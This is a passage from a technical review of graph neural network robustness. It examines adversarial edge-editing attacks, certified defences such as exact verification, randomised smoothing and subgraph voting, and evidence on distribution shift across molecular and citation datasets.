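| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |

At a budget of about 5%, the GCN is less accurate than a network that ignores the edges. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% lowered its accuracy from 74.8% to 53.0%, which is about 60 more errors on the 281 test nodes. If the test nodes have the average degree of Cora-ML, the larger budget allows about 60 more edits, or about one new error per additional edit. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.1% at a budget of 1% and to 51.6% at 5%.

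Newer defences do better, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, was the best defence on citation networks, misclassifying an average of 5% of targets after one edit. But the benchmark excluded attacks designed to circumvent a particular defence, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had found earlier results for GNNGuard and six other defences too optimistic.

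*RGDM* (2026) tests its defence against an attacker who knows how it works. The defence adds artificially generated graph structures to the training graph, and the attacker then edits the expanded graph, making up to 25% as many changes as there were original edges. RGDM significantly outperformed an earlier defence, SG-GSR, on every data set. This shows an improvement over one competitor under the attacks tried, but it doesn't establish a limit on the damage a stronger attack could do.

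### A node with three neighbours

None of these results contradicts the stability theorems. For example, a node in a graph of 3,000 nodes might have three neighbours, with features 1, −0.4 and −0.4. The network chooses between two classes by the sign of the aggregated value, and an adversary deletes the edge to the neighbour with feature 1.

| Aggregation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 | −0.8 |
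| Mean | 0.067 | −0.4 |
| Normalised sum | 0.000067 | −0.00027 |

The deletion moves the graph by only 0.0000002 in cut distance. Levie's theorem for normalised sums limits the change in output, averaged over all nodes, to $L$ times that distance. If only one node's output changes, it can change by up to 3,000 times the average limit, or $0.00067L$. The normalised sum in the example changes by 0.00033, which is within this limit even for $L = 1$. The sum changes by 1 and the mean by 0.47, so $L$ would have to be at least 1,500 for the sum and 700 for the mean, and larger in larger graphs. However, the theorem does not cover either of them on sparse graphs.

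The sign changes under all three aggregations, so the normalised sum is safe only if later layers don't magnify such tiny values. With $L = 10$, deleting one edge can change the node's score by at most 0.0067, and deleting all three can change it by at most 0.02. If scores are typically around 1, the attack has little effect because the network hardly uses the node's edges. For deleting all three to change the score by 1, $L$ must be at least 500, and with $L = 500$ deleting one edge can change the score by at most 0.33.

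The theorems for a fixed graph also allow large changes in the output here. In the degree-normalised operator $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, which has norm 1, an edge between two nodes with three neighbours each has the entry 1/3 (1/4 with the self-loops of a GCN). Deleting that edge is therefore a large perturbation, and a theorem about small perturbations hardly limits its effect.

Ngo and colleagues also tested Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks in which linked nodes often have different labels. They average about 16 and 42 edges per node, yet the best attacks made a GCN misclassify 62% and 70% of the targets with one edge change, so low degree cannot be the whole explanation. Many nodes may still have few neighbours despite these averages. The GCN may also have classified many of the targets by a narrow margin, so that a small change in the score was enough.

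### Certificates for one prediction

A certificate applies to one prediction on one graph, whereas a Lipschitz constant must hold for the most sensitive node in any graph. Suppose another node has three neighbours with features 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Deleting any two of its edges leaves a positive mean, and since the sign of the mean determines the class, the prediction cannot change. This prediction is therefore certified against two deletions, although a single deletion changes the same network's prediction at the node in the example above.

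**Exact verification** determines whether any permitted edit changes a prediction. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) marks as unknown every edge that the adversary may change. It then calculates upper and lower bounds on each node's values that hold whether or not each unknown edge is present. If the bounds don't show whether the prediction can change, the method repeats the calculation with one unknown edge present and again with it absent.

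One experiment computed the robustness radius for each of the 2,708 papers in Cora. This radius is the largest number of edits that cannot change the prediction for a paper, whichever edits are chosen. The networks have four layers, and the adversary can only delete edges.

| Robustness radius | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 580 | 535 | 529 |
| 1 | 349 | 356 | 330 |
| 2 | 172 | 212 | 178 |
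| 3 or more | 143 | 181 | 133 |
| No set of deletions works | 1,447 | 1,422 | 1,520 |
| Undecided after 10 minutes | 17 | 2 | 18 |

For about a fifth of the papers, one well-chosen deletion changes the prediction, and the choice of aggregation makes little difference to this share. More than half of the predictions withstand any number of deletions. Some of that robustness may be trivial, since the graph is directed, nodes have an average of two incoming edges, and deletions can't affect a node that has none. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

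The results are much worse when the adversary can also add edges. Lu and colleagues tested a sum-based network on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules with 18 atoms on average, using six budgets of one to five edits for each molecule. The network was robust in only 58 of the 1,128 cases. Each molecule whose prediction survives any one edit accounts for at least one of those 58 cases, so for at least 130 of the 188 molecules, adding or deleting one bond is enough to change the prediction. However, many of these edits would produce impossible molecules, because the adversary may connect any two atoms.

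Exact verification does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged, but it takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues know of no tool that gives exact results beyond four layers of width 32. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, cover the same three aggregations and apply their verifier to fraud data as well as molecules. With a very large edit budget, the edited graph could be any graph, so any such result would be meaningless (*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, 2024).

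**Randomised smoothing** works for networks of any size, but it replaces the original classifier with one that runs the network on many noisy copies of the graph and returns the most common answer. In one setting that Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested, each edge disappears from a copy with probability 0.4, and each missing edge appears with probability 0.001.

Suppose an adversary deletes all three edges of the example node. All three are already missing from $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, of the noisy copies of the original graph, and from 99.7% of the noisy copies of the edited graph. The vote on the edited graph therefore depends almost entirely on how the network classifies copies without these edges. In the worst case, all the wrong answers on the original graph are among that 6.4%, so wrong answers must make up less than half of those copies, or 3.2% of all copies. The certificate for three deletions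 requires the winning class to receive at least 96.8% of the votes, compared with 80% for one deletion.

One added edge is much harder to certify. It appears in only 0.1% of the copies of the original graph but in 60% of the copies of the edited graph, so the winning class needs more than 99.9% of the votes. In practice, vote shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

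The noise lowers accuracy because it removes real edges and adds random ones. In a graph of 3,000 nodes, the example node keeps an average of 1.8 of its three neighbours in each copy and gains three random ones, so most of the information it receives comes from random neighbours.

**Voting over subgraphs** avoids randomness. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes methods that divide the edges into fixed groups, classify the node in each resulting subgraph and take the majority vote. If every edge belongs to only one group, each edit can change at most one vote. If 60 subgraphs vote 45 to 15, up to 14 edits cannot change the prediction, because the worst result would be 31 to 29.

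Using more subgraphs can make the vote tolerate more edits, but it also makes each subgraph sparser. The example node has edges in at most three of the 60 subgraphs, so at least 57 votes depend on its own features alone. Both *AGNNCert* (2025) and *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that using more subgraphs increases the certified number of edits and reduces ordinary accuracy. The second paper also trains the classifiers on separate subgraphs, so its guarantee covers edits made before training. The certified number of edits is higher for node classification than for graph classification because the graphs in node-level data sets are much larger.

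Mujkanovic and colleagues tested defences without certificates and found no such trade-off. The more accurate networks also tended to be more robust. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the noise and splitting that these certificates need, rather than from robustness itself.

An adversary can also attack the certificates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues searched for edits that reduce the number of nodes certified against three deletions. With a budget of 5%, certified accuracy on Cora-ML fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, while the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The guarantee still holds, but only for the graph the classifier receives, which an adversary may already have edited.

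### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for harmful edits at each training step and trains the network on the edited graph, whereas the stability-constrained training of Cerviño and colleagues used random perturbations. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained networks with attacks that changed up to 20% of the edges. Their new attack still damaged these networks more than earlier attacks did. Training against the new attack added a small amount of robustness.

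Earlier tests made adversarial training look better than it is. In the common transductive setting, the test nodes and their edges are already in the graph during training, so a network can memorise the clean graph and ignore any later edits. Akhondzadeh and colleagues credit Lukas Gosch and co-authors with showing that adversarial training benefits from this memorisation, and therefore keep the test nodes out of the training graph.

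*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tests detectors on networks in which compromised computers open connections to random targets, or up to 1,000 new machines join. Detectors trained on mild versions of these changes consistently resisted severe versions better than ordinary detectors did. Because the targets are random, the study does not show how well the detectors would work against an adversary who chooses them.

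### Chosen edits and natural shift

A network that resists chosen edits may still do badly on naturally different graphs. A network that has memorised a graph is perfectly robust on that graph, but what it has memorised is of no use on a new one. A network can also be robust by ignoring the edges. On the Chameleon dataset, GNNGuard removed every edge, so no attack could change its predictions.

The main attack studies above cannot show whether networks that resist deliberately chosen edge changes are also more accurate under distribution shift, because they test on edited versions of the same graph that supplied the training nodes. Guo and colleagues' tests cannot show this either, because they deleted edges at random. Answering the question would require training many networks on the same task, measuring both properties and comparing how the networks rank on each.

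*GPromptShield* (2026) describes a defence that treats adversarial edges as out-of-distribution and trains a detector on edges generated by an attack. Despite the shared term, this problem is narrower than out-of-distribution generalisation. When a network is applied to a new family of molecules, every bond is genuine, so the detector should remove nothing. If it removes unfamiliar bonds anyway, it may discard information needed for the prediction.

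A certificate applies to natural changes as well as adversarial ones, provided they stay within its budget. If a citation index accidentally omits two references, a prediction with a robustness radius of 2 does not change. But the largest finite radius that Lu and colleagues found on Cora is 10 deletions. Certificates for edge deletions also don't cover a shift from older papers to newer ones, because that changes the nodes and their features as well as the edges.

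## Measurements on real data sets

Experiments on real graphs bear on three claims that each need their own evidence: that the distance between graphs predicts how much a network's output changes, that it predicts how much accuracy the network loses, and that a smaller Lipschitz constant improves accuracy under shift. Chuang and Jegelka measured both output change and loss of accuracy in 2022, while Rauchwerger and colleagues measured only output change. Wan and colleagues compared distance with error and tried penalties that reduce the Lipschitz constant.

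### Distance and output change

Chuang and Jegelka trained GINs of several depths on the molecules in MUTAG. Across random pairs of molecules, the Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) correlated strongly with the difference in the network's outputs. An older measure, the Wasserstein Weisfeiler-Leman distance (WWL), which compares averaged neighbourhood features instead of whole trees, hardly correlated with the output difference.

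Molecule size may explain much of this contrast. GIN's readout sums over all nodes, so larger molecules tend to get larger outputs. The TMD between two molecules also grows with their difference in size, whereas WWL compares shares of nodes and so largely ignores size. Comparing only molecules with the same number of atoms would show whether the TMD's trees explain anything beyond size.

Rauchwerger and colleagues used normalised sums and an averaged readout, which removes most of this size effect, but their networks were untrained. They generated 50 graphs of 30 nodes, each divided into two groups of 15. The probability of an edge was 0.5 within a group. Between groups, it rose from 0.1 in the first graph to 0.5 in the last, which therefore had no community structure. The DIDM distance from each graph to the last one correlated strongly with the difference in outputs. This is an easy test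 when all features are equal, because the main change that message passing can detect is the rise in edge density from 0.29 to 0.5.

The correlation weakened slightly in deeper networks and became noisier when the node features were random. Rauchwerger and colleagues suggest that the networks averaged out the random features, while the distance included them in full. On MUTAG and PROTEINS, a network with linear layers preserved the distances better than a GIN did. The researchers present these results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how strong the relationship is on real graphs.

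### Whether similar graphs have similar labels

The bound on error under shift also requires nearby graphs to have similar correct answers. A nearest-neighbour classifier tests this by giving each test graph the label of the closest training graph. On MUTAG, Rauchwerger and colleagues found that this classifier labelled 89.5% of test molecules correctly with either the DIDM distance or the TMD.

Carcinogenicity varies much less smoothly. Chuang and Jegelka trained a support vector machine classifier on chemicals tested in male rats, with only the TMD between molecules as input. Its best accuracy was 68.5%, and a GIN reached 64.6%. Always predicting the more common label would be right about 56% of the time. Molecules that are close in the TMD therefore often have different labels, even without any distribution shift.

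### Toxicity in four groups of rodents

The male-rat data are part of PTC, a collection that records which chemicals cause cancer in male mice, female mice, male rats and female rats. Chuang and Jegelka trained three-layer GINs on one group and measured the loss of accuracy on the other three. The Wasserstein distance between groups correlated with this loss at 0.712 when calculated from the TMD and at 0.489 when calculated from WWL.

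Wan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, using a distance based on estimated hidden positions of atoms. They fitted a model in which atoms with nearby positions are more likely to share a bond, and summarised each molecule by the mean and variance of its atoms' positions. They then calculated a Wasserstein distance between groups for each of the two classes and added the results. The summed distance had a correlation of 0.726 with the test loss and a rank correlation of 0.769. Their appendix, which describes the procedure in more detail, gives 0.751 and 0.580.

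These correlations come from only 12 pairs of training and test groups, and the pairs are not independent. The distance is the same in both directions, so there are only six distinct distances, and a single unusual group affects half of the pairs. Wan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for the correlation of 0.726, which treats the pairs as independent. A permutation test that accounted for the dependence would shuffle the names of the four groups. There are only 24 ways to do this, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04. Even if the 12 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be roughly 0.26 to 0.92. The gap between the TMD and WWL could therefore easily be due to chance.

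It is also unclear what shifts between the groups. Many chemicals appear in several groups, and the average molecule has between 14.0 and 14.6 atoms in all four. But a chemical can cause cancer in male rats and not in female mice, so the labelling rule changes, although Wan and colleagues assume in their theorem that it stays the same. Because they calculate the distance separately for each class, it changes whenever a chemical moves from one class to the other. The distance may therefore measure disagreement between labels as much as differences between molecules. Unlike Chuang and Jegelka's distance, it also requires labels for the test group, so it could not be used to predict errors in advance.

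In simulations where they controlled the shift in hidden positions, Wan and colleagues found that the loss on the target graphs rose with the shift and fell as the training graphs grew from 50 to 150 nodes. They attribute the fall to convergence, but the test graphs had 150 nodes, so the larger training graphs were also closer in size to the test graphs.

Wan and colleagues also checked the assumption that a few patterns make up the whole loss. On NCI1, between 10 and 20 directions contained 99% of the variance in a GIN's 256-dimensional graph vectors. This makes the assumption more plausible, although they measured the vectors rather than the loss. The eigenvalues fell almost exponentially, so including a few more patterns would sharply increase the penalty in their bound.

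### Size shift in proteins and molecules

Chuang and Jegelka sorted the PROTEINS graphs by number of nodes and divided them into eight groups of 125. The correlation between the TMD-based distance and the loss of accuracy on the other groups was 0.97 for networks trained on the largest graphs and 0.83 for networks trained on the smallest. But any quantity that rises steadily with the difference in size would correlate well here, including the group number.

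Part of the loss of accuracy may come from a change in the mix of labels. *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (Li, Koutra and Yan, 2023) reports that one class makes up 58% of the smaller half of the graphs in PROTEINS, but 10% of the largest tenth. A network that ignored its input and always predicted this class would therefore be 48 percentage points less accurate on the largest graphs. Chuang and Jegelka do not mention balancing the classes.

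Li and colleagues trained graph neural networks on small graphs from five biological data sets and tested them on graphs 2 to 10 times larger, with the same mix of labels as in a test set of small graphs. The eigenvalue distributions of the graphs' normalised adjacency matrices were about 2.6 to 3.1 times as far apart for graphs of different sizes as for graphs of similar size.

They attribute much of this difference to cycles, because larger molecules contain longer ones. When they lengthened the cycles in small graphs by inserting extra nodes, the relative difference between the two distances fell by 31 to 41 percentage points. However, their figures do not show that small and large graphs became more alike. On BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain, the relative difference fell almost entirely because the distance between graphs of similar size rose, from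 0.00184 to 0.00211. The distance between graphs of different sizes hardly changed, from 0.00566 to 0.00565. The other four data sets show the same pattern.

The distance between spectra also does not predict which data set is hardest. Graphs of different sizes had the closest spectra in BACE, yet GCN and GIN lost more accuracy there than on any other data set. NCI1 and NCI109 had almost identical distances, but GIN's score fell by 18 points on one and 29 on the other. These comparisons are rough because the tasks differ.

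Data from a single task avoid this problem. Wan and colleagues divided Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, into four equal groups by edge density. Average molecule size also differs between the groups, at 53, 31, 23 and 14 atoms. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN without regularisation, in per cent.

| Training group | Tested on 53 atoms | Tested on 31 atoms | Tested on 23 atoms | Tested on 14 atoms |
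|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 atoms | – | 74.5 | 69.3 | 53.3 |
| 31 atoms | 60.6 | – | 69.4 | 49.9 |
| 23 atoms | 68.6 | 75.6 | – | 53.8 |
| 14 atoms | 57.2 | 44.3 | 56.2 | – |

Networks trained on the largest molecules did worse the smaller the test molecules were. Networks trained on the smallest molecules did best on the largest ones, even though these are the furthest from the training set. Label balance may be one reason, since about 55% of the molecules in both the smallest and largest groups belong to the same class, compared with 32% and 38% in the middle groups. Accuracy also differed by 14 points between training on the 53-atom group and testing on the 31-atom group, and doing the reverse. A symmetric distance cannot explain that difference on its own.

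### Methods built for shift

Gui and colleagues found significant gaps between in-distribution performance and performance under shift on their GOOD benchmark. Li and colleagues tested how much of such a gap special training methods available in 2023 could close when the shift was in graph size. SizeShiftReg merges nodes in the training graphs to simulate a change in size, and penalises the network for reacting to it. CIGA is designed to find the part of each graph that determines its label. Li and colleagues' own method, size-insensitive attention (SIA), gives the network information about whether each node lies on a cycle and how long its cycles are, and uses this to weight the nodes.

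The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five data sets. F1 combines precision and recall, here apparently for the class labelled 1. The MLP is a network that ignores the edges.

| Network | Small graphs | Large graphs | Large, SizeShiftReg | Large, CIGA (version 2) | Large, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 52.0 | 21.2 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| GCN | 68.6 | 39.4 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Attention network | 71.2 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 56.2 | 56.6 |
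| GIN | 68.9 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 47.1 | 47.2 |

All three methods beat ordinary training on average, but even the best recovers less than 40% of the gap. The gains are also uneven. CIGA lowered GCN's score by 2 points on NCI109 and raised it by 20 on PROTEINS, which accounts for about 60% of its total gain over the five data sets. Scores on large graphs often varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

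The MLP loses about as much as the GNNs, so much of the gap cannot come from how networks process edges. The decision threshold may cause some of it. On large NCI1 molecules, the MLP's F1 score is only 3.4, which suggests that it almost never predicts class 1 correctly. Always predicting class 1 would give an average F1 score of about 65 on these test sets, more than any network in the table achieves on large graphs. If graph size mainly shifts a network's outputs to one side of the threshold, moving the threshold could recover some of the loss without changing the network.

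None of these methods limits the network's Lipschitz constant, and SIA can make a network less stable. In a ring of six atoms, SIA gives each atom the cycle length 6 as an input. Deleting one bond breaks the ring and changes that input to 0 at all six atoms. SIA still gave the best average scores on large graphs, probably because cycles contain information about the label that ordinary message passing misses.

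### Smaller Lipschitz constants

The best evidence that a smaller constant helps under shift is Gama and colleagues' MovieLens experiment, where networks trained with a stability penalty lost less accuracy when applied to other films. Wan and colleagues' results on Mutagenicity are less favourable. They compared the usual uniform penalty on squared weights with two versions that penalise either early or late layers more strongly. They used the product of the norms of the network's three weight matrices as a rough substitute for the Lipschitz constant.

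In 60 paired runs, the front-heavy penalty gave a smaller product than the uniform one 88% of the time, and the back-heavy penalty did so 85% of the time. Accuracy on the target groups fell by an average of 0.12 percentage points with the front-heavy penalty and 0.08 with the back-heavy one. The runs in which the product fell most also tended to have the worst accuracy relative to the uniform penalty, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.65 between the two changes.

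This does not show that a smaller constant is harmful, because networks that train for longer before early stopping may have both larger weights and higher accuracy. The product of norms can also greatly exceed the true Lipschitz constant. In another set of runs, with different penalty strengths, the front-heavy penalty beat the uniform one by 0.26 points and the back-heavy one by 0.21. On many of the transfers, those gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

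Wan and colleagues also tried five ways of dividing a fixed total penalty between the layers, one of them uniform. The best of the five beat the uniform division in 83% of runs, by an average of 0.42 points. They conclude that uneven penalties have a practical advantage, but they chose the best division by its accuracy on the target group. If only noise separated the five results, one of the four uneven divisions would still come first in 80% of runs.

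Their layer-sensitivity test added random noise to the weights of the trained networks, one layer at a time, and measured the change in loss on the target group. The noise ranged from 0.2% to 5% of the size of the layer's weights. With the uniform penalty, the average change was 0.00058 for the first message-passing layer, 0.00016 for the second and 0.00030 for the final classifier. Both uneven penalties made the first layer less sensitive. The high sensitivity of the first layer fits the theory that later layers amplify early errors, but if amplification were the only cause, the classifier would be the least sensitive, not the second layer. The test shows which layers are sensitive to errors in their weights, not how stable the network is to changes in the graph.
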